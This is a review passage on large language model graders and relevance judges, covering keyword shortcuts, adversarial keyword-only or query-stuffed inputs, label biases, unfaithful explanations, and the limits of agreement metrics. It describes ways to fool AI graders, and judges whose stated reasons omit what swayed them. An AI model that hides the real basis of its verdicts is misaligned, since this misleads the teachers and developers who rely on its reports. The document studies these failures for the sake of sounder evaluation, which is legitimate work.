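Wu, Saraf and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Scoring Processes*, tried to find out which rules a grader uses by having it write them down. Their grader was Mixtral, an open model with 47 billion parameters. They chose 12 questions, mostly on physics, from tests for middle school students. Experts had written a holistic and an analytic rubric for each question, and people had graded the students' answers.

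For each question, Mixtral had to write an analytic rubric. In the basic version, its prompt contained the experts' analytic rubrics for the other 11 questions as examples. Another version added up to five graded student answers to the question itself. A smaller language model then compared the meaning of Mixtral's rules with that of the experts' rules. Precision (*P*) is the share of Mixtral's rules that matched an expert rule, and recall (*R*) is the share of the expert rules that Mixtral had covered. The F1 score combines them:

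F1 = 2 × *P* × *R* / (*P* + *R*)

In a separate step, Mixtral used each rubric to mark 100 student answers per question. The researchers chose the answers so that all grades were equally common.

| Analytic rubric used for marking | F1 | Marking accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 34.8% |
| Mixtral's, from one example rubric | 0.580 | 49.2% |
| Mixtral's, from 11 example rubrics | 0.664 | 49.4% |
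| Mixtral's, from 11 example rubrics and graded answers | 0.350 | 48.4% |
| Mixtral's, from 11 example rubrics and the holistic rubric | 0.752 | 54.6% |
| The experts' | 1.000 | 50.4% |

Adding graded answers lowered the F1 score from 0.664 to 0.350, a statistically significant drop. Precision fell from 0.688 to 0.326, so about two thirds of Mixtral's rules didn't match anything the experts had asked for. Wu and colleagues examined the wrong rules for nine of the questions and found that most of those written after seeing graded answers contained no reasoning to check. For the question about heating water, one rule was that the student's model "shows the kinetic energy of the water molecules before and after heating". The second invented answer above would satisfy it.

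This is a predictable result of showing marks without reasons. Five graded answers show which words good answers contain, but the teacher may have been looking for something else that appears alongside those words. Human rubrics also contain rules that only check what an answer mentions. In a question about dye spreading in water, one expert rule requires the link between temperature and particle motion, while another requires only that the key to the student's drawing identify the water and dye particles. Such a rule does no harm if another rule checks the explanation.

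Accuracy fell by only one point despite the change in the rules, from 49.4% to 48.4%, or about 12 of the 1,200 answers. The likely reason, according to Wu and colleagues, is that students who mention these terms have probably also described the relationship correctly. As long as that holds, a grader can look for the terms and agree with the teacher about as often as before, so agreement alone is a weak check. If students learned that the terms were enough, they could leave out the explanation.

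The researchers also report a rank correlation of 0.94 between rubric quality and marking accuracy. But this comes from only the six rows of the table, four of which have accuracies within two points of one another. The table clearly shows that having a rubric is better than having none, but it is much weaker evidence that a rubric closer to the experts' leads to better marking.

The F1 score can also count a rule as wrong when it describes the same physics as the experts' rule. For a question about a ball in the heat, the experts wrote that air particles move faster when thermal energy enters the ball. Mixtral wrote that they move slower at a lower temperature, and the score counted this as a mismatch. The researchers defend the distinction, arguing that a student who understands cooling may not understand heating. Such mismatches were common when Mixtral had only one example rubric, so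 they don't explain the drop after it was given graded answers.

The main gap in the study is that Wu and colleagues inferred the use of keywords from the rubrics that Mixtral wrote, and did not test how it marked answers containing only keywords. A model may not follow its own rubric when it marks, whether the rubric is good or poor. The University of Georgia, where most of the researchers work, goes further in its account of the study and states that language models mark an answer as correct if it includes certain keywords. In the same account, Xiaoming Zhai, one of the researchers, describes "over-inferring", in which a student mentions a rise in temperature and the model concludes that the student knows the particles are moving faster. That may well happen, but a direct test would need answers like the second and third ones above.

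Mixtral was also a poor grader in general. Without a rubric, it did little or no better than guessing, which would get about 33% right on questions with three grades and 50% on those with two. Stronger models may not grade the same way.

### Older graders and made-up answers

Researchers had tested graders with bad answers before LLM graders became common. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, recount that early essay-scoring programs gave higher scores when a writer repeated whole paragraphs, and that phrases such as "on the other hand" could have an outsized effect. Later neural-network systems had similar problems. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM-based AES* (2025) reports that duplicating the text could fool an essay scorer built on DeBERTa.

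In *Automatic Short Answer Grading Using Neural Models*, Filighera (2023) found that the neural short-answer graders of the time were generally vulnerable to answers designed to fool them, and that their decisions relied at least partly on spurious correlations. She also found that existing attacks were difficult to use in an ordinary exam, so she developed one that was better suited to it. In *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems*, Yarmohammadtoosky, Zhou and colleagues (2025) cite simpler attacks from the same period. One grader accepted a random string of letters as correct, and a medical grader accepted 6–16% of answers made from the wording of the question, for example by copying out keywords that an expert had picked.

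Many of these older graders compared a new answer with answers that people had already marked, and nonsense can be rated as similar to a correct answer. A large language model reads the question and can recognise nonsense, so the rates at which nonsense fooled the older graders don't apply to it. A fluent answer that uses the right terms but explains nothing is a harder test for the model.

### Adding the right words to an answer

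Walsh and Ivan tested a grader based on models from OpenAI's GPT-5 family. It marks a test of personal and professional skills, in which students read or watch a scenario and write how they would respond. In one scenario, two friends who lead a group project disagree about how strict the schedule should be, and students explain how the two could have worked better with the group. The models check each answer for signs of the tested skill, here collaboration. A regression formula based on human ratings of other answers then turns those signs into a score from 1 to 5.

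The researchers took 545 real answers, added text to the end of each one and scored them again. They report the change as Cohen's *d*, the average difference relative to the spread of the scores. A *d* of 0.2 is usually considered small.

| Added text | Average score | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.11 | – |
| A sentence naming the skill being tested | 3.09 | −0.01 |
| A summary of the scenario | 3.12 | 0.01 |
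| A stock phrase about being respectful and non-judgmental | 3.28 | 0.16 |
| A second copy of the answer | 2.82 | −0.24 |

Naming the skill did not change the score, and repeating the answer lowered it, the opposite of the effect in older systems. This is good evidence that the grader does not simply count words or reward length. It is weaker evidence about subtler cues, because the added sentence, "This question is designed to assess collaboration", does not describe what the student would do. A grader unaffected by that sentence could still give too many marks for one that claims the skill without showing it.

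The stock phrase is closer to such a claim, and it did raise scores, but only by 0.17 points on average. The effect may have been larger for weak answers. The standard deviation of the scores fell from 1.17 to 1.02, which would happen if low scores rose more than high ones. Walsh and Ivan point out that the phrase has some relevant content, so part of the increase may be deserved. They tested only one such phrase and recommend studying others.

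They also paired each answer with a question it had not been written for. The average score fell from 3.11 to 1.69 when the new question tested a different skill, but only to 2.38 when it tested the same skill. The lowest possible score is 1, so the same-skill answers kept about two thirds of their points above the minimum without addressing the scenario. The researchers consider this penalty appropriate, and an answer about collaboration in another group does show something about the student. But the result also means that general talk about the right skill can earn a fair amount of credit.

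Both researchers work for Acuity Insights, the company that runs the test, so they have an interest in showing that its scoring is sound. They disclose this and acknowledge the limits of testing one system on one assessment. The added text always followed a complete answer, so the experiment doesn't show how the system would score the stock phrase alone.

### When the answer is a single word

Deng and colleagues used Qwen 2.5, an open model with 72 billion parameters, to grade answers from SciEntsBank, a public collection of school science questions with reference answers and expert labels. In one test, they replaced every student answer with the single word "solution". The grader rejected most of these answers but labelled 4.6% correct and another 5% partially correct.

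The justifications show how this can happen. On a question about the masses of the solutions in two cups, the grader marked the one-word answer correct on the grounds that the student had explained that the masses were equal because the concentrations were the same. The grader had taken that explanation from the question and the reference answer and credited it to the student. This is an example of the over-inferring that Zhai describes.

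The 9.6% is probably not a good estimate of how often keywords alone would succeed. The researchers used "solution" as an empty answer to every question, including many unrelated to it. A student would choose words that fit the question, and those might succeed more often.

They also found that accuracy fell most when a program replaced words in the answers with supposed synonyms. This isn't evidence that the grader relied on exact keywords, because the replacements could change an answer's meaning. In one case, the program changed "The motor will go on" to "The alarm will go off", and the grader was right to mark the new answer wrong.

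The grader did worse when it had to make finer distinctions. With two labels, correct and incorrect, its accuracy was 76% and its Cohen's kappa was 0.51. With five labels, these fell to 57% and 0.34. It was more lenient than the experts overall, and it often labelled irrelevant answers partially correct. The study calls its method "rubric-conditioned", but the prompt contained only the reference answer and the names of the labels. A more specific rubric, with rules for awarding each label, might have helped.

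### Which answers graders get wrong

Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, looked more closely at the mistakes. They had 17 open models with 0.8 to 14 billion parameters label answers from SciEntsBank and from Beetle, a similar collection on basic electricity. They then fitted a statistical model that estimates how good each grader is and how difficult each answer is to grade:

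*p*(right label) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − *b* + *u*)))

Here θ is the grader's ability, *b* is the difficulty of the answer, and *u* adjusts for a grader who is unusually good or bad at a particular question. If *u* is zero and θ equals *b*, the grader has a 50% chance of choosing the right label.

On the hardest fifth of the SciEntsBank answers, Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters) was right 16.6% of the time and Llama 3.1 (8 billion) 2.1%. These figures are low partly because an answer counts as hard when many graders got it wrong. Hard answers tended to be less similar in meaning to the reference answer and to show stronger signs of contradicting it. As difficulty increased, graders more often labelled contradictory and irrelevant answers partially correct, and they often labelled partially correct answers correct.

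Those are the mistakes one would expect from a grader that credits the right terms and overlooks what the student says about them. Cong and colleagues did not test that explanation, though, and a grader that picks the middle label whenever it is unsure would make some of the same errors. The graders were also small, so the results apply more to models a school could run on its own computers than to the strongest commercial ones.

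*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 890 results from studies of automated scoring, all on the same ten questions, half on science and half on reading. Automated scores agreed less with human graders on the reading questions, which depend more on interpreting a text. Agreement was also lower for models like GPT, which process text from left to right to predict the next word, than for models like BERT, which use the words on both sides. Larger models did somewhat better. Hardy advises readers to rely only on the direction of these effects, not their size.

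How consistently people marked a question did not predict how well language models marked it. One question asks for a character trait of a girl called Rose and a supporting detail from the story. Human graders agreed almost perfectly (0.97 on a version of kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily), while GPT-4 reached 0.50. In his own small tests, Hardy found that models often accepted "frustrated" or "helping" as traits, although these describe a feeling and an action in one scene. More detailed instructions made little difference. The models apparently gave credit for a word that described Rose even if it was not a character trait.

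Hardy suggests that models like GPT may rely too heavily on spurious cues in the wording. The meta-analysis is consistent with this but can't confirm it, because none of its variables measures whether a grader followed a cue, and reading and science questions differ in other ways too. Selective reporting may also distort the results. Of 75 studies that used a pretrained language model on these questions, 65 did not report the standard measure for all ten, and Hardy suspects that some researchers left out results that looked bad.

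The review also cites an earlier study relevant to Mixtral's trouble with graded examples. In that study, giving GPT models more graded answers did not improve their scoring and often made it worse. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have found such examples helpful, so the effect probably depends on the model and the examples.

### Rules that require a relationship

The simplest repair is to write the missing requirement into the rubric. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark for legal reasoning in German law, instructs its LLM grader of exam answers not to give points for mere keywords unless the student has defined the legal term and applied it to the facts of the case. In the science example, the rubric would require the answer to mention faster movement at higher temperature instead of "kinetic energy".

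The experiment with Mixtral gives only limited support for the benefit of such rules. The experts' analytic rubrics raised accuracy from 34.8% to 50.4%, but rubrics that Mixtral wrote after seeing graded answers reached 48.4%, even though many of their rules named only terms. At most two points of the gain therefore came from better rules, and the rest came from having a rubric at all. This is unsurprising, because terms and explanations tend to occur together in ordinary answers. The difference should be larger for students who use the terms without the explanation, but the experiment did not test such answers separately.

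Mixtral's accuracy was highest, at 54.6%, when it was given the experts' holistic rubric and wrote its own rules. This was four points higher than with the experts' analytic rubrics. Wu and colleagues suspect that Mixtral follows rules better when they are in its own style. A teacher could let a model draft the rules from a description of the levels, then check that each rule requires an explanation where one is needed.

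Zhao and Li (2026), in *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring*, have the grader score the relevant parts of an answer separately. It gives 0 to 4 points for each of five things:

- whether the answer includes the required concepts
- whether it relates them correctly
- whether the reasoning is complete
- whether it avoids contradicting the reference answer
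- whether it stays on the subject

GPT, DeepSeek and Qianwen each scored 996 SciEntsBank answers three times, and the final score was the average. Each model's averages separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUC between 0.872 and 0.909. A simple measure of the words an answer shares with the reference answer had an AUC of 0.741, and a classifier that combined several measures of length and shared words reached 0.756. The graders evidently used more than shared vocabulary. But 0.741 is well above chance, so keywords are reasonable evidence of correctness in ordinary answers.

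Contradictory answers averaged 1.27 points across the three models, compared with 3.08 for correct answers and 2.48 for partially correct ones. For all three models, the score for relating the concepts correctly also correlated more strongly with the experts' verdicts than the score for including them (0.65 against 0.61 for GPT, and 0.59 against 0.49 for Qianwen). This supports scoring relationships in a rubric, although the differences are modest. The study didn't compare the five-part rubric with a single overall mark from the same models, so it can't show that the rubric improved the grading.

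Averaging the five scores also lets an answer earn marks for keywords alone. An answer that only lists the required terms could get 4 points for concepts, 0 for relationships, 0 for reasoning, 4 for avoiding contradictions (since it contains no claims) and 4 for staying on the subject. Its average would be 12 / 5 = 2.4, almost as high as that of a typical partially correct answer. It would fail under the pass mark of 3 that Zhao and Li use for some of their results, but the student would gain from it where partial credit counts. A rubric could prevent this by capping the total whenever the score for relationships is low.

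A check for contradictions would therefore catch the third invented answer about heating water, which gets the change backwards, but would miss the second, which contains nothing false. To catch both, a rule must require the explanation.

### Finding the evidence before giving the mark

A grader that has to point to the relevant passage can less easily invent an explanation on the student's behalf. *AutoSCORE*, by Wang, Ding and colleagues, splits grading into two steps. First, a language model reads the answer and fills in a form with one field for each rubric requirement. A model then gives the mark based on the form, the rubric and the original answer.

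In one example, students have to say which plastic stretches most and suggest two improvements to the experiment. A valid conclusion and two improvements earn 3 points, and a conclusion with one improvement earns 2. One student concluded that plastic B stretched most, then suggested stating the type of plastic and the weight on each clamp. The grader's form recorded the conclusion and the suggestion about the weight but left out the type of plastic, so the mark was 2. A teacher can see that omission on the form and correct it if it was wrong, which wouldn't be possible if the grader returned only a number.

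The researchers compared this procedure with a single prompt that asks for the mark directly. The table shows agreement with human graders, using the same weighted kappa as in the meta-analysis:

| Task | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Llama 3.1, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.701 → 0.717 | 0.150 → 0.261 | 0.533 → 0.504 |
| Biology | 0.681 → 0.743 | 0.087 → 0.063 | 0.704 → 0.660 |
| English | 0.540 → 0.629 | 0.354 → 0.447 | 0.422 → 0.490 |
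| Long essays | 0.251 → 0.344 | 0.135 → 0.193 | 0.428 → 0.575 |

Agreement rose in nine of the twelve cases. The gains were most consistent for the English question and the essays, whose rubrics have several parts. In biology, where the mark depends mainly on how many required elements the answer names, both Llama models got worse. Wang and colleagues suggest that the task was too simple to benefit and that errors in the form carried over into the mark. In a sample of science answers, for example, the number of experimental design improvements recorded on the form differed from the human count 28% of the time.

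The procedure also takes longer, since it uses two prompts per answer. It protects against the keyword shortcut only if the form records more than whether a keyword appears. An answer could satisfy a field for "mentions kinetic energy" with the keyword alone. The researchers didn't test answers that contain keywords without an explanation, so the table shows better agreement on ordinary answers but doesn't show whether the procedure makes graders rely less on keywords.

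### Training on answers that only look right

The fourth repair adds bad answers to the training data. Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues tested it on ACTA, which grades the short diagnoses that medical students write after reading a description of a patient. ACTA finds the most similar answer that people have already marked and, if the two are close enough, gives the new answer the same mark. On real answers it is almost as accurate as a person.

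The researchers simulated three strategies that students might try when they don't know the diagnosis. They sampled words from the patient description, had ChatGPT summarise the description, or combined a correct diagnosis with plausible wrong ones, which the exam's guidelines count as an incorrect answer. They marked all of these answers wrong, added 70% of them to the training data and tested ACTA on the rest. In a second experiment, they trained it on two of the strategies and tested it on the third. The table shows how often ACTA accepted the bad answers.

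| Simulated answer | Before training | Trained on all three strategies | Trained on the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words from the description | 6.1% | 1.7% | 6.7% |
| Summary of the description | 18.9% | 3.6% | 4.0% |
| Correct and wrong diagnoses together | 43.5% | 4.1% | 6.7% |

Training on all three strategies cut the acceptance rates to about 4% or less, and accuracy on real answers stayed high. This works for a grader like ACTA because a list of words from the description may once have been closest to a correct diagnosis, but now has other such lists nearby, all marked wrong.

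The last column shows how well training protects against tricks that are missing from the training data. It protected well against summaries and mixed diagnoses, but the grader still accepted words copied from the description about as often as before training. That strategy is the closest to a keyword-only answer, so an exam board would have to include keyword lists in the training data to protect against them.

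For comparison, the researchers gave GPT-4 the question and the answer without any special training. It accepted 11% of the answers made of words from the description, 3% of the summaries and 1% of the mixed diagnoses. GPT-4 was much better than the untrained ACTA at rejecting mixed diagnoses, which fits the finding by Khatore and colleagues that hedged answers usually fail with newer models. It accepted more of the answers made of copied words than ACTA did, but the test used only 100 answers of each kind, so the difference between 11% and 6.1% could be chance. GPT-4 also accepted 6% of the incorrect answers from real students.

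This method doesn't transfer directly to a grader that works from a prompt alone, because the grader's parameters don't change. A teacher could instead include a keyword-only answer among the graded examples, with a mark of zero and a sentence explaining the mark. The examples that misled Mixtral were ordinary student answers with grades but no explanations, so that experiment doesn't show whether a well-chosen counterexample would help. Shinoda and colleagues' results give some reason for optimism, because the shortcuts their models learned most easily also took the fewest counterexamples to correct. However, their models learned from thousands of training questions, and a prompt has room for only a few.

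## Why agreement with human graders can hide the problem

Researchers usually validate an LLM grader by having it and one or more people mark the same answers. They accept the grader if it agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026) did this for conversations that test conflict resolution and project management. Two experts agreed with a kappa between 0.45 and 0.64, and an LLM agreed with the experts about as well. The researchers then used only the LLM's ratings for their further results.

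The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of answers on which the grader and the person give the same mark. Two graders who pass almost everyone will often agree by chance, so many studies report Cohen's kappa instead. As with the word classifiers, it is (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ), but here *P*ₒ is the share of matching marks and *P*ₑ is the share that would match if each grader kept the same pass rate but ignored the content of the answers. When marks lie on a scale, researchers often use quadratic weighted kappa, which weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a three-mark gap counts nine times as much as a one-mark gap. Quadratic weighted kappa is the most common measure in the studies that *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025) reviews.

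### One grader, two results

Accuracy and kappa both depend on which answers are in the sample. Suppose a grader passes every keyword-only answer, meaning one that has the expected terms but not the explanation, and marks all other answers correctly. A teacher checks it on 100 answers, five of them keyword-only, and finds that it is 95% accurate. A few years later, students have learned that the terms are enough. In a new sample of 100, 25 students who would have written some other wrong answer now write a keyword-only one, which brings the total to 30 and lowers the same grader's accuracy to 70%.

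| | At first | After students learn the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60 | 60 |
| Keyword-only answers | 5 | 30 |
| Other wrong answers | 35 | 10 |
| Answers the grader passes | 65 | 90 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 70% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.89 | 0.29 |
| Keyword-only answers passed | 100% | 100% |

At first, the teacher passes 60% of the answers and the grader passes 65%. By chance, they would both pass 0.60 × 0.65 = 39% and both fail 0.40 × 0.35 = 14%, so *P*ₑ is 0.53 and kappa is (0.95 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53) = 0.89. Few pairs of human graders agree that well. The grader uses the same rule in both columns, and only the students have changed.

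The first column describes an ordinary validation sample, in which most students who use the terms also explain them. That is probably also why Mixtral's accuracy hardly changed when its rules got worse. Similarly, Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues measured an F1 score of 0.98 for ACTA on real answers, although it accepted many of the bad answers they simulated.

Kappa does correct for one weakness of plain accuracy. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 language models judged whether comments on faulty student programs were valid. Most accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but caught less than 25% of the invalid ones. Only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid, so a judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would be 91% accurate, but its kappa would be only about 0.24. That low kappa would reveal the problem, but kappa can't reveal a judge's failures on a type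 of wrong answer that hardly occurs in the sample.

A low kappa can also be hard to interpret when one label is rare. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark for rule-breaking by coding agents, reports a kappa of 0.85 for Gemini 3 Flash on one measure but −0.01 and −0.02 on two others, and attributes the negative values largely to the rarity of those violations. If 2 of 100 cases are violations and the judge flags two other cases instead, agreement is 96%, chance agreement is 96.08%, and kappa is −0.02. The judge missed both violations, but two cases are too few to show how good it is, and so are five keyword-only answers.

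### Matching people without making the same mistakes

A model may agree with people as well as they agree with each other and still make different kinds of errors. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 excerpts from mathematics tutoring sessions. Two researchers classified the cause of each student's error, such as an arithmetic slip or a gap in understanding, or recorded that the excerpt didn't contain enough information to tell. Their kappa was 0.588 before they discussed their disagreements and settled on final labels. Kappa with those final labels was 0.524 for GPT-5.6 Terra, 0.559 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.597 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

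By the usual standard, the models did about as well as a person, although they missed the researchers' preset benchmark of 0.70. But they agreed much more closely with one another (0.755–0.781), because they shared a mistake. Whatever the right category was, their most common error was to diagnose a gap in understanding. They did so in 35% of the cases that humans had finally labeled as impossible to tell. One student had correctly worked out part of a division when the recording became unclear, and all three models diagnosed a gap in understanding.

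This error resembles the over-inferring that Zhai describes, except that here the models inferred misunderstanding instead of understanding. The study didn't test for keywords, and its small sample deliberately included many difficult cases. But it does show that a second or third model is a poor check on the first. The majority label of the three models had a kappa of 0.568, lower than Gemini's alone. In the study of programming feedback, a majority vote of all 14 judges caught only 19.2% of the invalid comments.

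### Search results stuffed with the query

In *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that agree well with people also follow keywords. They presented the work in December 2024, so the models they tested are now old. The task comes from web search, where developers evaluate a search engine by labelling how relevant its results are to a query. The labels run from 0 (nothing to do with the query) to 3 (perfectly relevant, with the exact answer).

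Nine models from Anthropic, Cohere, Meta and OpenAI labelled 4,222 passages for 129 queries. Human judges working for NIST, the US standards institute, had already labelled the same passages. Each model used three prompts. The basic one only described the scale, another also asked for an explanation, and a third asked how useful the passage would be for a report.

Most of the larger models agreed with the judges about as well as people had agreed with each other in earlier studies. The comparison is approximate because those studies used other collections of texts. When the researchers reduced the labels to relevant or not relevant, GPT-4 with the basic prompt matched the judges on 73% of the passages and GPT-4o on 79%. Kappa, calculated from the published rates, is about 0.47 for GPT-4 and 0.52 for GPT-4o.

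GPT-4 erred mostly by calling irrelevant passages relevant. It labeled 53% of the passages relevant, compared with 33% for the judges. The passages it wrongly called relevant contained 80% of the query's words on average, while those it correctly rejected contained 69%. This suggests that the shared words influenced the label, but passages that share words with a query are often close to it in subject, which could also explain the difference.

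To separate the two, the researchers made passages that could not be relevant, so the right label was always 0. They drew 100 words at random from a collection of English texts and inserted the query at a random place. With the basic prompt, GPT-4 labelled about 26% of these passages perfectly relevant. It made fewer such errors when the researchers scattered the query's words through the passage instead of inserting the query whole, and when they used either of the other two prompts. GPT-4o made far fewer of these errors, especially with random words.

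The researchers also inserted queries into real passages that both the judges and the model had labelled 0. GPT-4 raised its label more often for these than for the random passages, but with the basic prompt it usually raised the label only to 1, meaning the passage seems related to the query but doesn't answer it. That label is easier to defend because the passage now mentions the subject, so the random passages are clearer evidence of a shortcut.

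In another test, the researchers added a statement that the passage contained the exact answer. Every large model except Cohere's Command-R+ still labelled all the random passages 0. The words of the query misled most of these models more than an outright claim of relevance did.

Across the 27 combinations of model and prompt, kappa and the average error in the keyword tests had a correlation of −0.678. Graders that agreed better with people tended to make smaller keyword errors, so kappa is useful for weeding out poor graders. But a linear fit on kappa accounts for only 46% of the variation in keyword error. The basic prompt, for example, did well on kappa but was much more vulnerable to inserted queries. The 27 results also come from only nine models, including small ones that agreed poorly with people. The correlation is therefore little help in choosing between two graders that both match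 human agreement, and it doesn't show that raising a grader's kappa would make it ignore keywords.

Alaofi and colleagues add that this weakness matters most in the cases where people need the labels. Search engines often return irrelevant passages because they contain the query's words, and a grader that reacts to the same words will wrongly label those passages relevant.

### Newer models

Keyword errors still occur, but the published repeat tests mostly cover small open models. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) added one sentence to the start of passages that both people and the model had labelled irrelevant. For the query "do goldfish grow", the added sentence was either the query itself, a remark that "goldfish" and "grow" appear together as an example of word grouping, or a real answer that used neither word.

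Once the query was inserted, Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) labelled most of the passages perfectly relevant. It also labelled the remark about word grouping much the same as the real answer. Mistral (7 billion) and Qwen 3 (8 billion) were fairly robust to the inserted query, and Qwen still labelled the remark 0 in most cases. Kappa would have given some warning here, since it was 0.25 for Gemma and 0.42 for Qwen on ordinary passages from one of the two test collections. The models' confidence would not have helped, because Gemma assigned its wrong "relevant" labels an average probability of 0.989 and its right ones 0.987.

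Somewhat larger models can also make this mistake. In *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment*, Vo, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) found that inserting the query raised the rate of false "relevant" labels by at least 5 percentage points for GPT-OSS-20B and 12 for Qwen3-32B.

None of these experiments tested the strongest commercial models of 2026. The nearest evidence comes from Walsh and Ivan, whose grader, built on GPT-5 models, did not give higher scores to answers that named the tested skill. It also generally scored answers in short, simple words and sentences about as high as more elaborate ones. Together with GPT-4o's results, this suggests that stronger models are less susceptible to bare keywords. It would be unsafe to assume this of a particular grader without testing it, because susceptibility differed widely even between models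 of similar size.

### Do a grader's reasons reveal the cue?

Many LLM graders explain their marks, so a teacher might hope to catch a shortcut by reading the explanations. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested whether that works, using 100 pairs of answers to factual questions from Reddit and 100 pairs of short stories. The researchers asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to pick the better text in each pair and briefly say why. After the texts, the prompt labelled one as from 2025 and the other as from 1950, or one as written by a human and the other by a language model. The researchers invented these labels, then swapped them without changing the texts.

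GPT-4o chose the first factual answer 72% of the time when it was labeled 2025 and the second was labeled 1950, but 42% of the time when the labels were swapped. At least 30 of the 100 verdicts therefore depended on the date. For Gemini the difference was 16 points. On stories, Gemini chose the first one 22 points more often when it was labeled as human and the second as a language model than when those labels were swapped. The explanations referred to qualities such as clarity and completeness, and none mentioned a label.

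A date can be fair evidence about a factual answer, since an old answer may be out of date, and a judge that gave this reason would at least make the date's influence visible. The problem for a teacher is that the explanation gives no sign of that influence.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, tested six models with six kinds of label, adding the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The table shows some of the contrasting results. The shift is the change in how often the judge chose the first text when the labels were swapped. A negative shift means the judge leaned towards the second label listed.

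| Judge | Labels | Texts | Shift (points) | Explanations mentioning the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2025 / 1950 | Stories | 71 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Educated / uneducated | Stories | 74 | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2025 / 1950 | Factual answers | 32 | 57% |
| Gemma 3 (27 billion) | 2025 / 1950 | Factual answers | 37 | 46% |
| Qwen3-235B | Black / White | Factual answers | −3 | 46% |
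| Gemma 3 (27 billion) | Black / White | Factual answers | 0 | 25% |

Unlike most other models, Qwen and Gemma often mentioned the labels in their explanations. Qwen mentioned the author's education in 76% of its explanations of factual verdicts. But a mention does not reliably show that a label had influence, since both models often mentioned ethnicity while showing almost no overall preference based on it. Across all models and labels, the average shift was larger for stories (23 points) than for factual answers (18), although mentions were rarer for stories (2% against 10%). Gender labels had no consistent effect and never appeared in the explanations.

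In an example from Hardy, ChatGPT gave the same third-grade essay 1 point out of 2 when the prompt called the student White and 0 when it called the student Black. It justified the first mark by citing "several" spelling and grammar errors and the second by citing "numerous" ones. A chatbot's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a single pair can't show that the label caused the difference, and the 2026 study found no consistent effect of ethnicity. But the example does show how easily a chatbot can fit an explanation to either mark.

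These experiments used labels attached to a text, not keywords within it, and the judges gave their verdicts before their reasons. A model that reasons at length before deciding might reveal more. For keywords, the best available example is the grader that accepted the one-word answer "solution". A teacher who read only its justification would have found nothing wrong. Changing the cue and checking whether the mark changes is more reliable than reading the justification.

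### What a validation report should add

*LLJ Cards* (2026), a reporting checklist, asks people who use LLM graders to record the known risks, along with the source and limitations of their cases. Three more figures would show whether keywords are one of those risks.

The most direct measure of the problem is how often a grader passes keyword-only answers. A tester can create these by taking correct answers, keeping the terms, and removing or reversing the explanation. Some should be fluent sentences, which are harder to reject than random words. The set also has to be large enough, since a grader that passes none of 100 such answers could still have a true error rate of up to about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The test should also include correct explanations in unusual words, because otherwise a grader that only became stricter would appear to have improved.

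False positives also need to be reported separately. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark of Brazilian university entrance questions, an LLM grader agreed with two human reviewers on 89.5% and 87.0% of the judgments, with kappas of 0.69 and 0.64, compared with 0.82 between the reviewers. Most of the grader's errors were false positives, which the paper describes as the better kind of error for a benchmark that ranks models. That is reasonable if every model benefits equally. But if the errors come from keywords, models that use more of the expected terms will gain more, and the ranking can change.

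Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to use separate error rates to correct a score. If *p* is the share of answers the grader passes, *q*₁ the share of correct answers it passes and *q*₀ the share of wrong answers it fails, the estimated share of correct answers is

(*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1).

In the invented example, the grader at first passes 65% of answers. It passes every correct answer and fails 35 of the 40 wrong ones, or 87.5%. The formula gives (0.65 + 0.875 − 1) / 0.875 = 0.60, which is the true share of correct answers. After students learn the rule, the grader passes 90% of answers. With the old error rates, the formula now gives 0.89, but still only 60% of the answers are correct.

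The correction fails because it assumes that the grader's error rates stay the same, and a new trick changes them. The grader now marks only 10 of the 40 wrong answers as wrong, and with *q*₀ = 0.25 the formula gives 0.60 again. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends judging graders by their balanced accuracy, here the average of *q*₀ and *q*₁, and also looking at the error rates for each label. Balanced accuracy has the same problem. It doesn't depend on how many answers are wrong, but it does depend on the kind of wrong answers, and in the example it falls from about 94% to 62.5%. A school would have to check a sample of new answers by hand from time to time and report errors on keyword-only answers separately.

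The remaining figure is a word-overlap baseline, the agreement with human marks that a simple program reaches by counting the words an answer shares with the reference answer. In the invented example, if every correct answer contains the expected terms, a program that looks only for those terms would pass the same 65 answers as the LLM grader. Its accuracy would also be 95% and its kappa 0.89, so those figures would be no evidence that the grader understood anything. Zhao and Li's graders clearly beat such a baseline, but a grader can do that on ordinary answers and still pass keyword-only ones, so the comparison can't replace a direct test.

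## Feedback scored by its likeness to the expected text

A short answer has a recorded mark, so a researcher can count how often a grader matches it. Written feedback is harder to check, because two teachers may give a student different advice and both be right. Researchers score a model's feedback by the words it shares with a teacher's feedback, by the similarity of the two texts' embeddings, by an LLM grader's verdict, or by ratings from teachers and students. Counting shared words takes the least effort and is the easiest method to fool.

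### Counting shared words

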